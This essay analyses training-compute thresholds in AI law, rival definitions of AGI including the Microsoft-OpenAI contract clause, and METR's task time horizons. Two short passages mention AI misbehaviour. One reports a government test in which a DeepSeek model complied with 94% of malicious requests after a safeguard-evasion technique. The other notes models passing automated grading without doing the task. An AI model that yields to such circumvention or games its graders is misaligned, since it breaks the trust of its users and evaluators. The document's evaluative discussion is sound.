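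Developers also use more compute after training ends, by running models for longer or letting them try again. If a system solves a problem 20% of the time and the user can recognise a correct answer, ten independent attempts raise the chance of success to 89% without changing the training total. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while total computing capacity grew 2.6 times. Those figures don't show how much an extra attempt adds to danger, but training compute now covers less of what determines a system's performance.

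In distillation, developers train a small model on the output of a large one. In January 2025 DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples from its reasoning model R1 to train smaller models, including one with 32 billion weights. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens, each pass through them to train that model took 6 × (3.2 × 10^10 weights) × (4 × 10^9 tokens), or about 8 × 10^20 operations, less than a ten-thousandth of the EU threshold. The model beat OpenAI's o1-mini on a competition mathematics test. The first text of New York's law, in the State Senate's earlier bill, defined "knowledge distillation" and covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in compute. The amended law does not define the term.

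In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim, who helped develop the estimation methods, and Leonie Koessler gave the standard defence of using compute in regulation. They argued that compute generally rises with capability, that a developer can know the total before training starts, and that outsiders can check it. They proposed compute as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination, but argued against using it alone to decide which safeguards a developer needs.

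This is a better defense of the European law than of the American ones. Europe's threshold is a presumption that a developer can rebut, and the Commission can add a dangerous model that falls below it. In the three states the threshold is part of the definition, so a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations is not a frontier model whatever it can do. California's legislators were aware of this gap and wrote in their findings that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may come to pose catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need another law.

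Europe's second stage is also weaker in practice than on paper. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026), an MLex report from February 2026, says the Commission had postponed work on the criteria for designating models. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) lists a review of the compute threshold among the tasks the Commission kept. By April the Commission had still not committed to a new threshold, although experts and governments had urged it to set one and tens of models would soon pass the old one, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

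Supporters of a higher threshold have different reasons. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany hoped to ease the burden on local firms. Yoshua Bengio, who backed a revision, also wanted developers to have a way to rebut the presumption.

One alternative is a threshold that moves with the largest models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 by the end of 2028. If the law covered models within a factor of ten of the largest run so far, it would cover a steady 14 to 16 a year. But a model would then leave the list because someone else had trained a bigger one, even though the model itself was no safer than before.

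There is little evidence from testing models for risk. DeepSeek's R1, built on V3 and so probably well below 10^25, matched OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and programming tests when it came out. In September 2025 the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested a later version with a common technique for getting round safeguards. The model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American reference models. The centre also found that DeepSeek's models lagged behind the American ones in cybersecurity and software engineering. The agency is not a neutral judge of a foreign rival, and these are only a few models, but the results suggest that training compute is some guide to what a model can do and very little guide to whether its developer has made it refuse malicious requests.

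### Is the legal number still the engineers' number?

Estimators and lawmakers don't call training compute a boundary object, but we can ask the five questions drawn from Star and Griesemer's work about it. Engineers and regulators share the task of deciding which models deserve scrutiny, and regulators could not do it without the engineers' counts.

They can also tell when one of them has misunderstood. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) defines training compute as a cumulative number of operations "per second", the same mistake as in RAND's footnote. Read literally, a threshold of 10^25 operations per second would require ten billion of the chips in the worked example to run at once. An engineer would spot this mistake immediately, but nobody could correct a mistake about "dangerous capability" so quickly.

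Each group also has a more precise version for its own work, and these versions have come to differ. The engineers' total covers the final version of a model. The European total also covers the operations another model uses to generate synthetic training data, and the American totals cover any fine-tuning the developer adds later. None of the laws counts an eight-bit operation for less than a sixteen-bit one, although the export rules do. A developer whose model is close to a threshold may therefore have to keep two or three totals for it.

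There are some common rules for recording training compute, much like Grinnell's instructions to collectors. One method estimates compute from the hardware used, and another from the number of weights and the amount of training data. The two roughly agreed for Llama 3.1, but they are less useful when a company publishes neither its chip-hours nor its token count.

The weakest point is how changes in one group's version of the number reach the others. At the Berkeley museum, new records led biologists to redraw their maps. Engineers have found that algorithms improve and that the compute used to run a model matters, but the European threshold has stayed at 10^25 since negotiators settled on it in 2023. SB 53 provides for such updates. By January 2027 and each year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition of a frontier model, considering whether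 developers can know their status before training and whether outsiders can verify it. The legislature can ignore the advice, and lawmakers removed a power that would have let the attorney general adjust the definitions by regulation.

Training compute works as a boundary object for engineers and regulators when they use it to measure size, but it works poorly when they use it to measure danger. Economists and security scholars use the same unit, but mostly to measure a company's whole research budget or the speed of a chip.

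### Testing the filter

Evaluators can find out whether the threshold is a good first filter by testing models on both sides of it. Suppose they gave the same biological and cybersecurity tests, with the same tools and number of attempts, to 100 models released in one year. Of the 20 models that took more than 10^25 operations to train, 15 reached a dangerous score, as did 8 of the 80 below the threshold. The filter would have found 15 of the 23 dangerous models and led to 5 unnecessary reviews. Evaluators could then check whether a different threshold, or benchmark scores instead of compute, would miss fewer dangerous models for the same number of reviews.

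The 8 missed models would be the most informative. If most of them were distilled from models above the threshold, a rule on distillation like the one New York dropped would help more than a lower threshold. If most were trained with better algorithms, the threshold is out of date. Such a study is feasible for models whose weights are public, but companies with private models below the threshold are not legally required to take part.

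Developers' own totals would also be useful for detecting avoidance. Tax economists look for reported incomes that bunch just below the level at which a higher rate begins. If training totals bunched just below 10^25, some companies would probably be choosing the size of their models, or their counting method, to avoid the law, and the threshold would become a worse guide to which models are dangerous.

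## AGI and transformative AI: does a flexible milestone help or mislead?

Unlike a wrong figure for training compute, a claim that AGI has arrived can't be corrected until someone chooses a definition of AGI. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, also declared that AGI had arrived. In *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), the AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, observed that neither man had named a definition or a test.

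The people who coined the term did not attach a test to it either. By about 2000, according to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, people were using "artificial intelligence" for chess programs, spam filters and the voice guides in shopping centres. In 2001 a group of researchers planning a book about the field's original ambition, a machine with the full range of human intelligence, needed another name for it. They rejected "Real AI" and "Synthetic Intelligence" before Shane Legg suggested "artificial general intelligence". Around 2005 Mark Gubrud, a physicist, pointed out in an online discussion that he had used the term in a 1997 article about military automation and the risks of new technology, which hardly anyone in AI had read.

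### What each definition counts as success

Legg went on to co-found DeepMind. In *Levels of AGI* (2024), he and colleagues at Google DeepMind defined AGI by how well a system performs tasks, rating both depth (how well it performs) and breadth (whether its skills are narrow or general). A "competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" one at least as well as the top tenth, and the scale ends at "superhuman". Autonomy has a separate scale, so a system that only answers questions can still rank high. The researchers thought that most earlier uses of "AGI" meant a general system at the competent level, and they rated the chatbots of the time one level lower, as "emerging". They described what a good set of tests would require but did not build one.

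OpenAI's Charter (2018) defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Economists can connect this definition to wages and occupations. But an employer may replace a worker with a machine because the machine is cheap, whether or not it is as intelligent as the worker. The Charter also doesn't specify whether the systems must be doing the work or only be able to do it.

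In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and 32 co-authors, including the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, ask whether a machine has the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They adapted tests that psychologists use on people, covering ten abilities such as reasoning, memory and visual processing, and weighted the abilities equally. GPT-5, a 2025 model, scored a little under 60%. It knew a great deal but could barely form new long-term memories. The method's weakness is that a test of human memory may measure something else in a machine.

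François Chollet, an AI researcher, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill at tasks it has not prepared for (2019). He thinks performance is the wrong thing to measure, since someone who has practised ten thousand crosswords may solve the next one quickly without being clever. His ARC-AGI benchmarks consist of unfamiliar puzzles that ordinary people find easy. In the 2025 competition, the best entry solved 24% of the hidden puzzles in the second version of the benchmark.

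People who work on policy often care less about what a machine can do than about how it affects people. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, used "transformative AI" to mean AI that causes a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. His colleague Ajeya Cotra later gave the term a numerical threshold: software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast if people used it wherever it was profitable. At 3% annual growth, output doubles in about 23 years, and at 30% it doubles in under three. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has suggested a lower standard of 10% growth, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*.

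An economist can look for transformative AI without having an opinion about minds. It could also arrive without AGI, for instance through systems that excel only at designing drugs and batteries. But growth figures come out after the economy has changed, too late for a regulator who wants to prevent harm. Cotra's definition assumes that people use the software wherever it would be profitable. Researchers can therefore apply her test sooner, but they have to argue about what would happen if people did use it that way.

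Some scholars refuse to define AGI. In *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that disputes about AGI are partly about which abilities and futures are worth wanting. If they are right, more evidence about machines will not end these disputes.

### One claim, run through the definitions

In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), Aguilera Briones, a management researcher at a Mexican university, tests what happens when people apply these definitions to the same claim, that current systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Aguilera Briones wrote the claim as a composite of arguments from 2023 to 2025, so it is not attributed to any one person.

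Aguilera Briones separates DeepMind's levels from the looser and more popular idea that AGI means beating people at most cognitive tasks. The claim holds only under the looser idea, and only if everyone accepts the tasks the claimant picked. The phrase "a well-educated adult" makes the claim sound more demanding than it is. Hendrycks and his co-authors require a machine to match that adult on all ten abilities, while the claimant requires it to win only on some tasks. A model that writes a better essay than a lawyer but cannot remember yesterday's conversation would pass the claimant's test and fail Hendrycks's.

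The systems in Aguilera Briones's sources date from 2025 or earlier, and GPT-6 Astra changes some of the answers.

| What counts as success | Verdict on systems of 2023 to 2025 | What late 2026 adds |
|---|---|---|
| Beating people at most cognitive tasks | Yes, if the claimant's choice of tasks is acceptable | Yes, on a much wider choice of tasks |
| Reaching the "competent" level on DeepMind's scale | No, only "emerging" | Plausible, but nobody has built the full set of tests |
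| Doing most economically valuable work | Undecided, for lack of evidence about jobs | Still no sign of it in employment |
| Matching an educated adult on ten abilities | No, mainly because of memory | Probably still no |
| Learning new skills efficiently | No | Depends on the software around the model |
| None: the term should not have a threshold | No verdict | No verdict |

The largest change is in learning efficiency. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can explore unfamiliar environments and work out the goal without instructions. The AGI Society reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the organisers' standard software and 99.9% with software that let it keep OpenAI's record of its reasoning from one step to the next. The claim failed a strict definition in 2025 but may now meet it. Chollet would want more than one good score, though, since he has said that AGI will be here when nobody can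 devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI.

His definition does not settle which of the two scores to use. A scientist comparing models from several companies needs to test them all with the same software, but a customer would buy the model with OpenAI's software and might reasonably see no reason to test it without that software.

Evidence from the economy points the other way. Huxiu cites a European Central Bank survey in which companies that used AI intensively were, if anything, more likely to be adding staff. It also reports that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than expected. An AI system that ran a small shop in San Francisco fell behind on the rent, approved leave indiscriminately and lost $62,000 in four months. One shop proves little, but this evidence does not suggest that machines outperform people at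 most paid work.

As for memory, Huxiu says that Astra invented useful notation while solving problems but then discarded it, so it could not build on earlier tasks in later ones. A similar weakness kept GPT-5's score down.

Disagreement about whether AGI has arrived does not prove that it hasn't. Huxiu argues that it does, because a system that had really crossed the line would leave nothing to dispute. But the definitions measure different things, so a machine could satisfy any one of them for years while failing another. People who think the term should not have a threshold would never agree that a machine had crossed one.

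Aguilera Briones also rated the definitions on five points: whether they yield a test, require breadth, take a position on autonomy, name the comparison group and stay stable over time. The popular definition, the only one under which the claim held, received the lowest rating on four of them. This suggests that claims that AGI has arrived are easiest to make under the definitions least fit for a public ruling, but the evidence is weak because one person chose the definitions, invented the criteria, wrote the claim and gave the ratings. Aguilera Briones concedes this and adds that nobody has yet checked whether a second judge would give the same ratings.

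### Living with someone else's definition

The paper's most original idea is the "definition-taker", Aguilera Briones's term for a country that buys and regulates AI using thresholds it did not write and cannot revise. Most countries are in this position, while a few laboratories, governments and benchmark designers write the definitions. The nineteen Latin American countries in one index produce about 6.6% of the world's output but receive about 1.12% of global AI investment.

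Instead of writing its own definition, a definition-taker can employ people to document where an imported one fails and to refuse particular changes to it, which costs far less than building data centres. It can also join the bodies that set standards. Aguilera Briones admits to a professional interest in this advice, which continues a wider research programme.

European and American laws on advanced AI rely on training compute rather than AGI, so AGI is not the best example of the problem. A country that copied the European threshold would be a definition-taker in a more practical sense, since it would have no say in when the threshold changes.

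### What a loose word makes possible

People can use a vague goal before they know enough to state a precise one. Someone choosing a test for AGI in 2019 might well have picked professional exams, and would then have had to announce AGI in 2023, when GPT-4 passed a simulated bar exam. Because the goal was still open, researchers could learn from such results that passing exams is a poor guide to whether a system has an educated person's other abilities.

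The term also helped people organise and raise money. A series of workshops took the book's title as its name from 2006, and researchers with an unfashionable ambition could find one another. In 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, a company whose stated purpose was to build AGI. In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to develop AGI.

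This cooperation fits Galison's account of trade, since Microsoft and OpenAI could exchange computing power for access to models regardless of what each thought AGI was. Aguilera Briones similarly concedes that a definition can be vague if it is meant to help people converge on a shared vocabulary, but not if it is meant to trigger a legal right.

AGI does badly, though, on the five questions that follow from Star and Griesemer's account of boundary objects. Aguilera Briones does not apply that term to AGI. Several groups have their own precise definitions, such as the Charter's and Chollet's, but they share no rules for recording whether a system qualifies. Two people who both expect AGI by 2030 cannot tell whether they expect the same thing, and a result on one group's test need not affect another group's definition. A benchmark such as ARC-AGI-3 does better on these questions, because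 two laboratories that run it in the same way can find each other's mistakes.

### Why some want to drop it

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that the term leads researchers into several traps. One is an illusion of consensus, in which a shared term makes researchers think they share a goal. Another is "generality debt", in which people postpone hard decisions about engineering and society because they expect a general system to take care of them. They recommend that researchers state specific goals, pursue several at once and involve more disciplines in choosing them.

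The commission's proposed race shows the danger of a flexible milestone. If two governments race to build AGI but define it differently, each may believe the other is about to win, and they have no agreed way to check.

Company leaders have expressed doubts too. In February 2025 Nadella dismissed self-declared AGI milestones as "nonsensical benchmark hacking" (Slashdot, *What is AGI?*). That August Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called AGI "not a super useful term" (The Decoder). OpenAI had already drawn up a five-level scale of progress in 2024, and Fortune (2024) noted that none of the levels was labelled AGI.

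These doubts deserve less weight than a disinterested expert's. When Nadella spoke, Microsoft stood to lose valuable rights if OpenAI declared AGI. Altman has also said on a podcast that "we built AGI" and that the world hardly noticed, according to Reuters. His newer goals are no clearer. He and his chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, want a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, and said they would define what that means when the time comes. Dropping "AGI" does little good if another loose word replaces it, so the advice from Blili-Hamelin and colleagues about specific goals matters more than their objection to the name.

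### The clause that needed a meaning

For almost seven years, a great deal of money depended on the definition of AGI. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI insisted that Microsoft's rights to its technology would end once OpenAI achieved AGI. The contract became public years later as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. In almost the same words as the Charter, it defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*, a copy of a news item from The Verge.

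That sentence works in a mission statement, but a judge would have had trouble applying it. Reuters lists some of the difficulties. The contract did not settle which humans the system had to outperform, or whether anyone could measure this before employers used it. Many jobs also have no clear economic value. According to press accounts that Aguilera Briones summarises, OpenAI would initially decide whether it had succeeded.

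In 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on a more precise definition of AGI, which The Information reported a year later. OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems were able to generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) sets out the sequence. This definition was easier to measure, but it had little to do with intelligence. Alphabet, Google's parent company, made about $100 billion in profit in 2024 alone, mostly from advertising. The phrase "able to generate" also left room for argument about profits not yet earned.

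By 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft wanted opposite answers to the question of whether AGI had been reached. OpenAI was paying Microsoft about 20% of its revenue, and those payments would essentially stop at AGI. OpenAI's executives reportedly discussed declaring AGI based on a coding agent that could outperform an advanced human programmer, and Microsoft worried that they would do so too early, according to Windows Central. Microsoft could have sued, but the case might have taken years.

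Under a new agreement in October 2025, an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). The payments would continue until the panel verified one, and Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models until 2032 whatever the panel decided. The agreement also limited training compute in case Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to build AGI itself.

In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft stated that the contractual definition of AGI and the process were unchanged (OpenAI, 2026). Two months later they stopped tying the payments to AGI. OpenAI would pay Microsoft the same percentage until 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI, 2026). Microsoft's licence would run to 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. OpenAI's April announcement of these terms does not mention AGI. Willison concluded that the clause was dead, but Aguilera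 Briones notes that the public documents do not reveal whether the panel still has any function.

The companies first based the trigger on a description of work, then on an amount of profit, then on a panel's judgement, and finally on dates and a cap. Except for the panel's judgement, each new trigger was easier to verify than the last and had less to do with general intelligence.

Reuters compares the clause with catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose money if a disaster strikes. Vague terms led to a five-year legal fight over a hurricane in 2008, and issuers have since moved towards triggers such as the wind speed at a given place. But with such a trigger, a company can suffer a ruinous flood and receive no payout because the wind was too light.

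One contract cannot prove that a loose term always fails when money depends on it. The companies did not explain why they changed the terms in April 2026, and they settled other matters in the same deal. OpenAI could now sell through Microsoft's rivals, and Microsoft stopped paying a share of its own sales of OpenAI products, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026). OpenAI never formally declared that it had reached AGI, so the panel had no claim to judge and might have judged one well.

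A second contract may use the term. Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026) relayed a report that $35 billion of Amazon's money would depend on an AGI milestone or a stock-market listing. According to GeekWire, the listing appears in the public filings, but the other trigger is redacted. GeekWire took Altman's statement that OpenAI was not making new deals "that stop when AGI gets reached" as a sign that the redacted trigger is not AGI. But a milestone that releases a payment does not stop a deal, so his statement does not rule out AGI.

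Brockman welcomed the world to the AGI era about four months after OpenAI's payments to Microsoft stopped depending on the term. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept". A year earlier, a formal declaration could have ended Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue, and Microsoft's lawyers would have examined every word. Siegler calls AGI a marketing term, and by September OpenAI could use it that way without affecting those payments.

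### Would a fixed definition bring agreement?

If people who agree on a definition of AGI in advance also agree about which systems meet it, the term's vagueness does little harm, because anyone who needs precision can write a definition first or use Chalmers's method of elimination. If they still disagree about which systems meet it, defining the term has not removed the vagueness, and the milestone misleads even careful people.

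Researchers could test whether a flexible milestone helps or misleads by asking engineers, economists, security scholars and lawyers to judge the same AI systems separately, using the same test results. Half of the judges would get only the term "AGI". The others would first agree on a written definition that fixed the tasks, the comparison group, the required reliability and cost, and the software around the model. The definition should cover the software because, if judges had agreed only to use ARC-AGI-3 with a pass mark of 80%, one of Astra's two scores would have passed and the other failed.

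The systems would have to be close to the threshold for AGI. Suppose two judges each call two of 20 systems AGI but choose different ones. They give the same answer on 16 of the 20, or 80%, but don't agree on any system that qualifies. Two judges who each picked two systems at random would agree on 82% on average.

The experiment should also include people with money at stake, because Microsoft and OpenAI agreed on a definition in 2019 and fell out when one of them stood to gain from a verdict. An investor and a company could both sign the definition, with a real payment depending on the result. Researchers could then record how many signatories accept the verdict and how many decide that the definition was wrong. If someone rejects a verdict that costs them nothing, they probably meant something by AGI that they left out of the definition, and the researchers should ask what it was.

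## Task time horizons: does a measure keep its meaning when other fields use it?

METR's time horizon is defined more precisely than "AGI". METR has specified the tasks, the people it compares models with and what counts as success, so anyone who doubts a published horizon can rerun the analysis on METR's public data. But the number is used much more widely than the analysis. Forecasters use it to predict when AI will automate research, and newspapers and at least one US senator have used it to argue about how fast AI is progressing. METR does not call the horizon a boundary object, but this section asks whether it works as one.

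### How METR calculates a horizon

METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. It times them on self-contained tasks that a program can grade, such as writing a function or training a classifier. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the length of a task as the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes an hour, another takes four and a third gives up, the length is two hours, because the failed attempt does not count.

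METR then gives the same instructions to a model with a scaffold and runs it about six times on each task. Reviewers look for runs in which the model passed the automated grading without doing the task, and rescore those runs.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes people t minutes. A more capable model has a higher α, and β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. At a 50% success rate the odds are even, so the left side is zero and log₂ t = α/β.

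Suppose α is 4.2 and β is 0.6. At a 50% success rate, log₂ t is 4.2/0.6, or 7, so the 50% horizon is 2⁷, or 128 minutes. At an 80% success rate, the odds are four to one, and the natural logarithm of four is about 1.39. So log₂ t is (4.2 − 1.39)/0.6, or about 4.7, which gives an 80% horizon of about 26 minutes.

| Time the task takes people | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 97% |
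| 26 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours 8 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 24% |

The gap is about as large for real models. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a LessWrong thread, gives GPT-5's horizon as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. At 99%, the horizon on the invented curve would be 38 seconds. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because estimating one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a single broken task could change the result.

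A model with a given 50% horizon can be much more likely to succeed on some tasks of that length than on others. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A manager who learned which tasks were in the first group could rely on the model for them, so a horizon of about two hours can understate how useful it is to someone who knows it well.

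### The models outgrow the tasks

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (March 2025) introduced the method. Its 170 tasks took people between a second and 16 hours. GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of about two seconds, and METR's estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, was 56 minutes. That is nearly eleven doublings in six years, or about one every seven months. METR cautioned in its launch post, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), that models still could not reliably do the work of a remote assistant and that the link between the trend and real-world impact was unclear.

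In January 2026 METR (2026) released a second version of the suite. It removed 15 tasks, added 73 and revised 53 others, for a total of 228. It also moved the tests to different software. The published horizons for the same models changed.

| Model | First suite | Second suite | 95% range, second suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | 1.6 to 7.5 minutes |
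| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |

Because the older models' horizons fell and the newer ones' rose, the trend became steeper. The doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for models released since 2024. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. Over the whole period since 2019, the doubling time stayed at 196 days, but METR reused the oldest models' scores instead of retesting them.

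The second suite was soon too easy as well. METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the others. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a measured horizon of about 12 hours, with a range from 5.3 to 66 hours. In March METR corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on those of older models. In May it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. In June METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not set an upper limit on what the model could do.

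The 228 tasks are therefore now too short to measure the best models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR update published in November 2026, adds tasks that would take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones. Timing people on longer tasks is expensive. If METR asked four people to attempt each of 50 week-long tasks, it would have to pay for 8,000 hours of skilled work, about four working years, and some attempts would fail. METR can estimate the times instead, but the horizon then depends on how well experts guess the length of jobs that nobody has done.

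### Forecasters: from a trend to a date

Ajeya Cotra, whose definition of transformative AI rests on economic growth, now works at METR. In January 2026 she predicted a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. In March she called her forecasts much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), but she did not take the 12 hours literally because the task suite was nearly saturated.

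Forecasters who want a date for automated research have to choose how long a time horizon it requires and extend the trend to that length. Opus 4.6 was 3.8 doublings short of a 167-hour working month. A model would reach a month in February 2028 if horizons double every 196 days, or in January 2027 if they double every 89 days. The error range for Opus 4.6 spreads the possible dates further apart. If its true horizon was 66 hours and the faster rate holds, the date was June 2026, and if it was 5.3 hours and the slower rate holds, the date is October 2028.

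Choosing a higher success rate delays the date again. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes that at a seven-month doubling time, models need about 14 more months to do at an 80% success rate what they can now do at 50%. A forecast date given without a success rate could therefore shift by more than a year, depending on which rate is meant. One commenter on tdo's thread used the 80% figure as evidence against the steep curve in the scenario *AI 2027*, though GPT-5's 50% figure would have fitted that curve better.

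METR's newer tests give reasons to doubt the larger assumption that research consists of long software tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its researchers judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In a November assessment that Anthropic could review and edit before publication, METR (2026) called Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above an earlier model on verifiable tasks but thought the new model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. Researchers also have to choose which experiments to run, and no program can grade that choice on the same day.

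### Economists: from a horizon to a share of work

Economists want to know what share of paid work AI can take over, and *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of the economics of software, comes closest to using the horizon to estimate it. The study fits a line to the logarithm of the horizons and extends the line to a workday, a workweek, a workmonth and a workyear of 2,000 hours. It keeps more of METR's cautions than most users of the measure do. It omits models with horizons above 16 hours. It also states that its bands leave out the uncertainty in METR's choice of tasks, and that its projected dates are not forecasts of when AI will replace software products.

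Turning the horizon into a share of work requires several more assumptions. Suppose a bookkeeping firm does 100 tasks a week. Fifty take 16 minutes each, thirty take 128 minutes and twenty take eight hours, for a total of 237 hours. Suppose also that the invented curve with a 50% horizon of 128 minutes holds for bookkeeping.

The same horizon gives five different estimates of the share of the firm's work that AI could do, from 6% to 80%. An economist might call 80% of the work automatable, because 80 of the 100 tasks are no longer than the horizon. But the model would complete only about 63 of the 100 tasks, because it fails half of the two-hour ones and sometimes fails the short ones. Those successes cover about 35% of the hours, since the firm spends most of its time on the eight-hour jobs. If the firm uses AI only where it succeeds at least 80% of the time, it can hand over the 16-minute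 tasks, which are half of its tasks but only 6% of its hours.

None of these figures includes the cost of running the model or of finding its mistakes. METR doesn't try to measure either, and economists would need both.

The assumption about bookkeeping is also doubtful. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examined areas such as self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, with less reliable data than for software. METR found similar exponential trends but different horizons, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. The same model could have a horizon of minutes in one occupation and days in another.

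### Officials and journalists: "AI can work alone for two hours"

METR's FAQ begins by explaining that time horizons are measured in the hours people need for a task, not the hours an AI agent can act on its own. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a model with a two-hour horizon might finish a two-hour task in half an hour. Solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems doesn't give a model a longer horizon, because each problem is still a one-hour task.

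People mix up the two kinds of hours anyway. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), a short online summary, says the latest models solve eight-hour expert tasks in under two hours. METR's study did not measure that. Eight hours was the longest task length in the summary's range, and two hours was o3's horizon.

Some writers drop the success rate when they say what a time horizon means. Poleg, in *The Task Horizon*, correctly says that his chart uses a 50% success rate, but then describes the horizon as the length of work that AI can complete "reliably". Epoch AI explains the method accurately, but in its summary it calls the horizon the longest task that a model can complete. Both descriptions are misleading, because a model with a two-hour horizon fails some ten-minute tasks and completes some eight-hour ones.

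Journalists also report the doubling of the time horizon as a doubling of ability. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) describes AI as getting "twice as good" about every seven months. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects to all such claims, arguing that no existing scale measures ability in equal steps the way a thermometer measures temperature.

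Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found evidence for a narrower version of this objection. The two Berkeley statisticians reanalysed METR's results for 26 models, dropping the assumption that a task's difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time it takes people. In their analysis, difficulty barely rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. A model that goes from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one has therefore improved much less than one going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both horizons grew tenfold.

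This may also explain why GPT-4's horizon fell by more than half between METR's suites. When four-minute and eight-minute tasks are about equally hard, a small change in scores moves the horizon a long way. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially.

The chart's political influence depends on its simplicity. Nguyen and Fithian write that it helped build support for slowing AI development, including from Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* calls the chart a key reference for the International AI Safety Report. Someone can make a good case for slowing down without understanding a logistic curve, but the chart supports only one premise of that case, that AI is improving rapidly at software tasks. Whether the improvement is dangerous depends on what else the models can do and who is using them.

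### Horizons and real work

In 2025 METR ran a randomised trial of AI on ordinary software work, which can be compared with benchmark scores. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they had expected it to make them faster and afterwards believed that it had.

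The trial and the horizon are consistent. METR's contractors are new to each task, so a two-hour task would take a new hire two hours, but someone who knows the project might need 20 minutes. A model can match the new hire and still slow the expert down, because the expert has to explain the job and check the result. The trial also tested people working with AI, whereas the horizon measures AI working alone.

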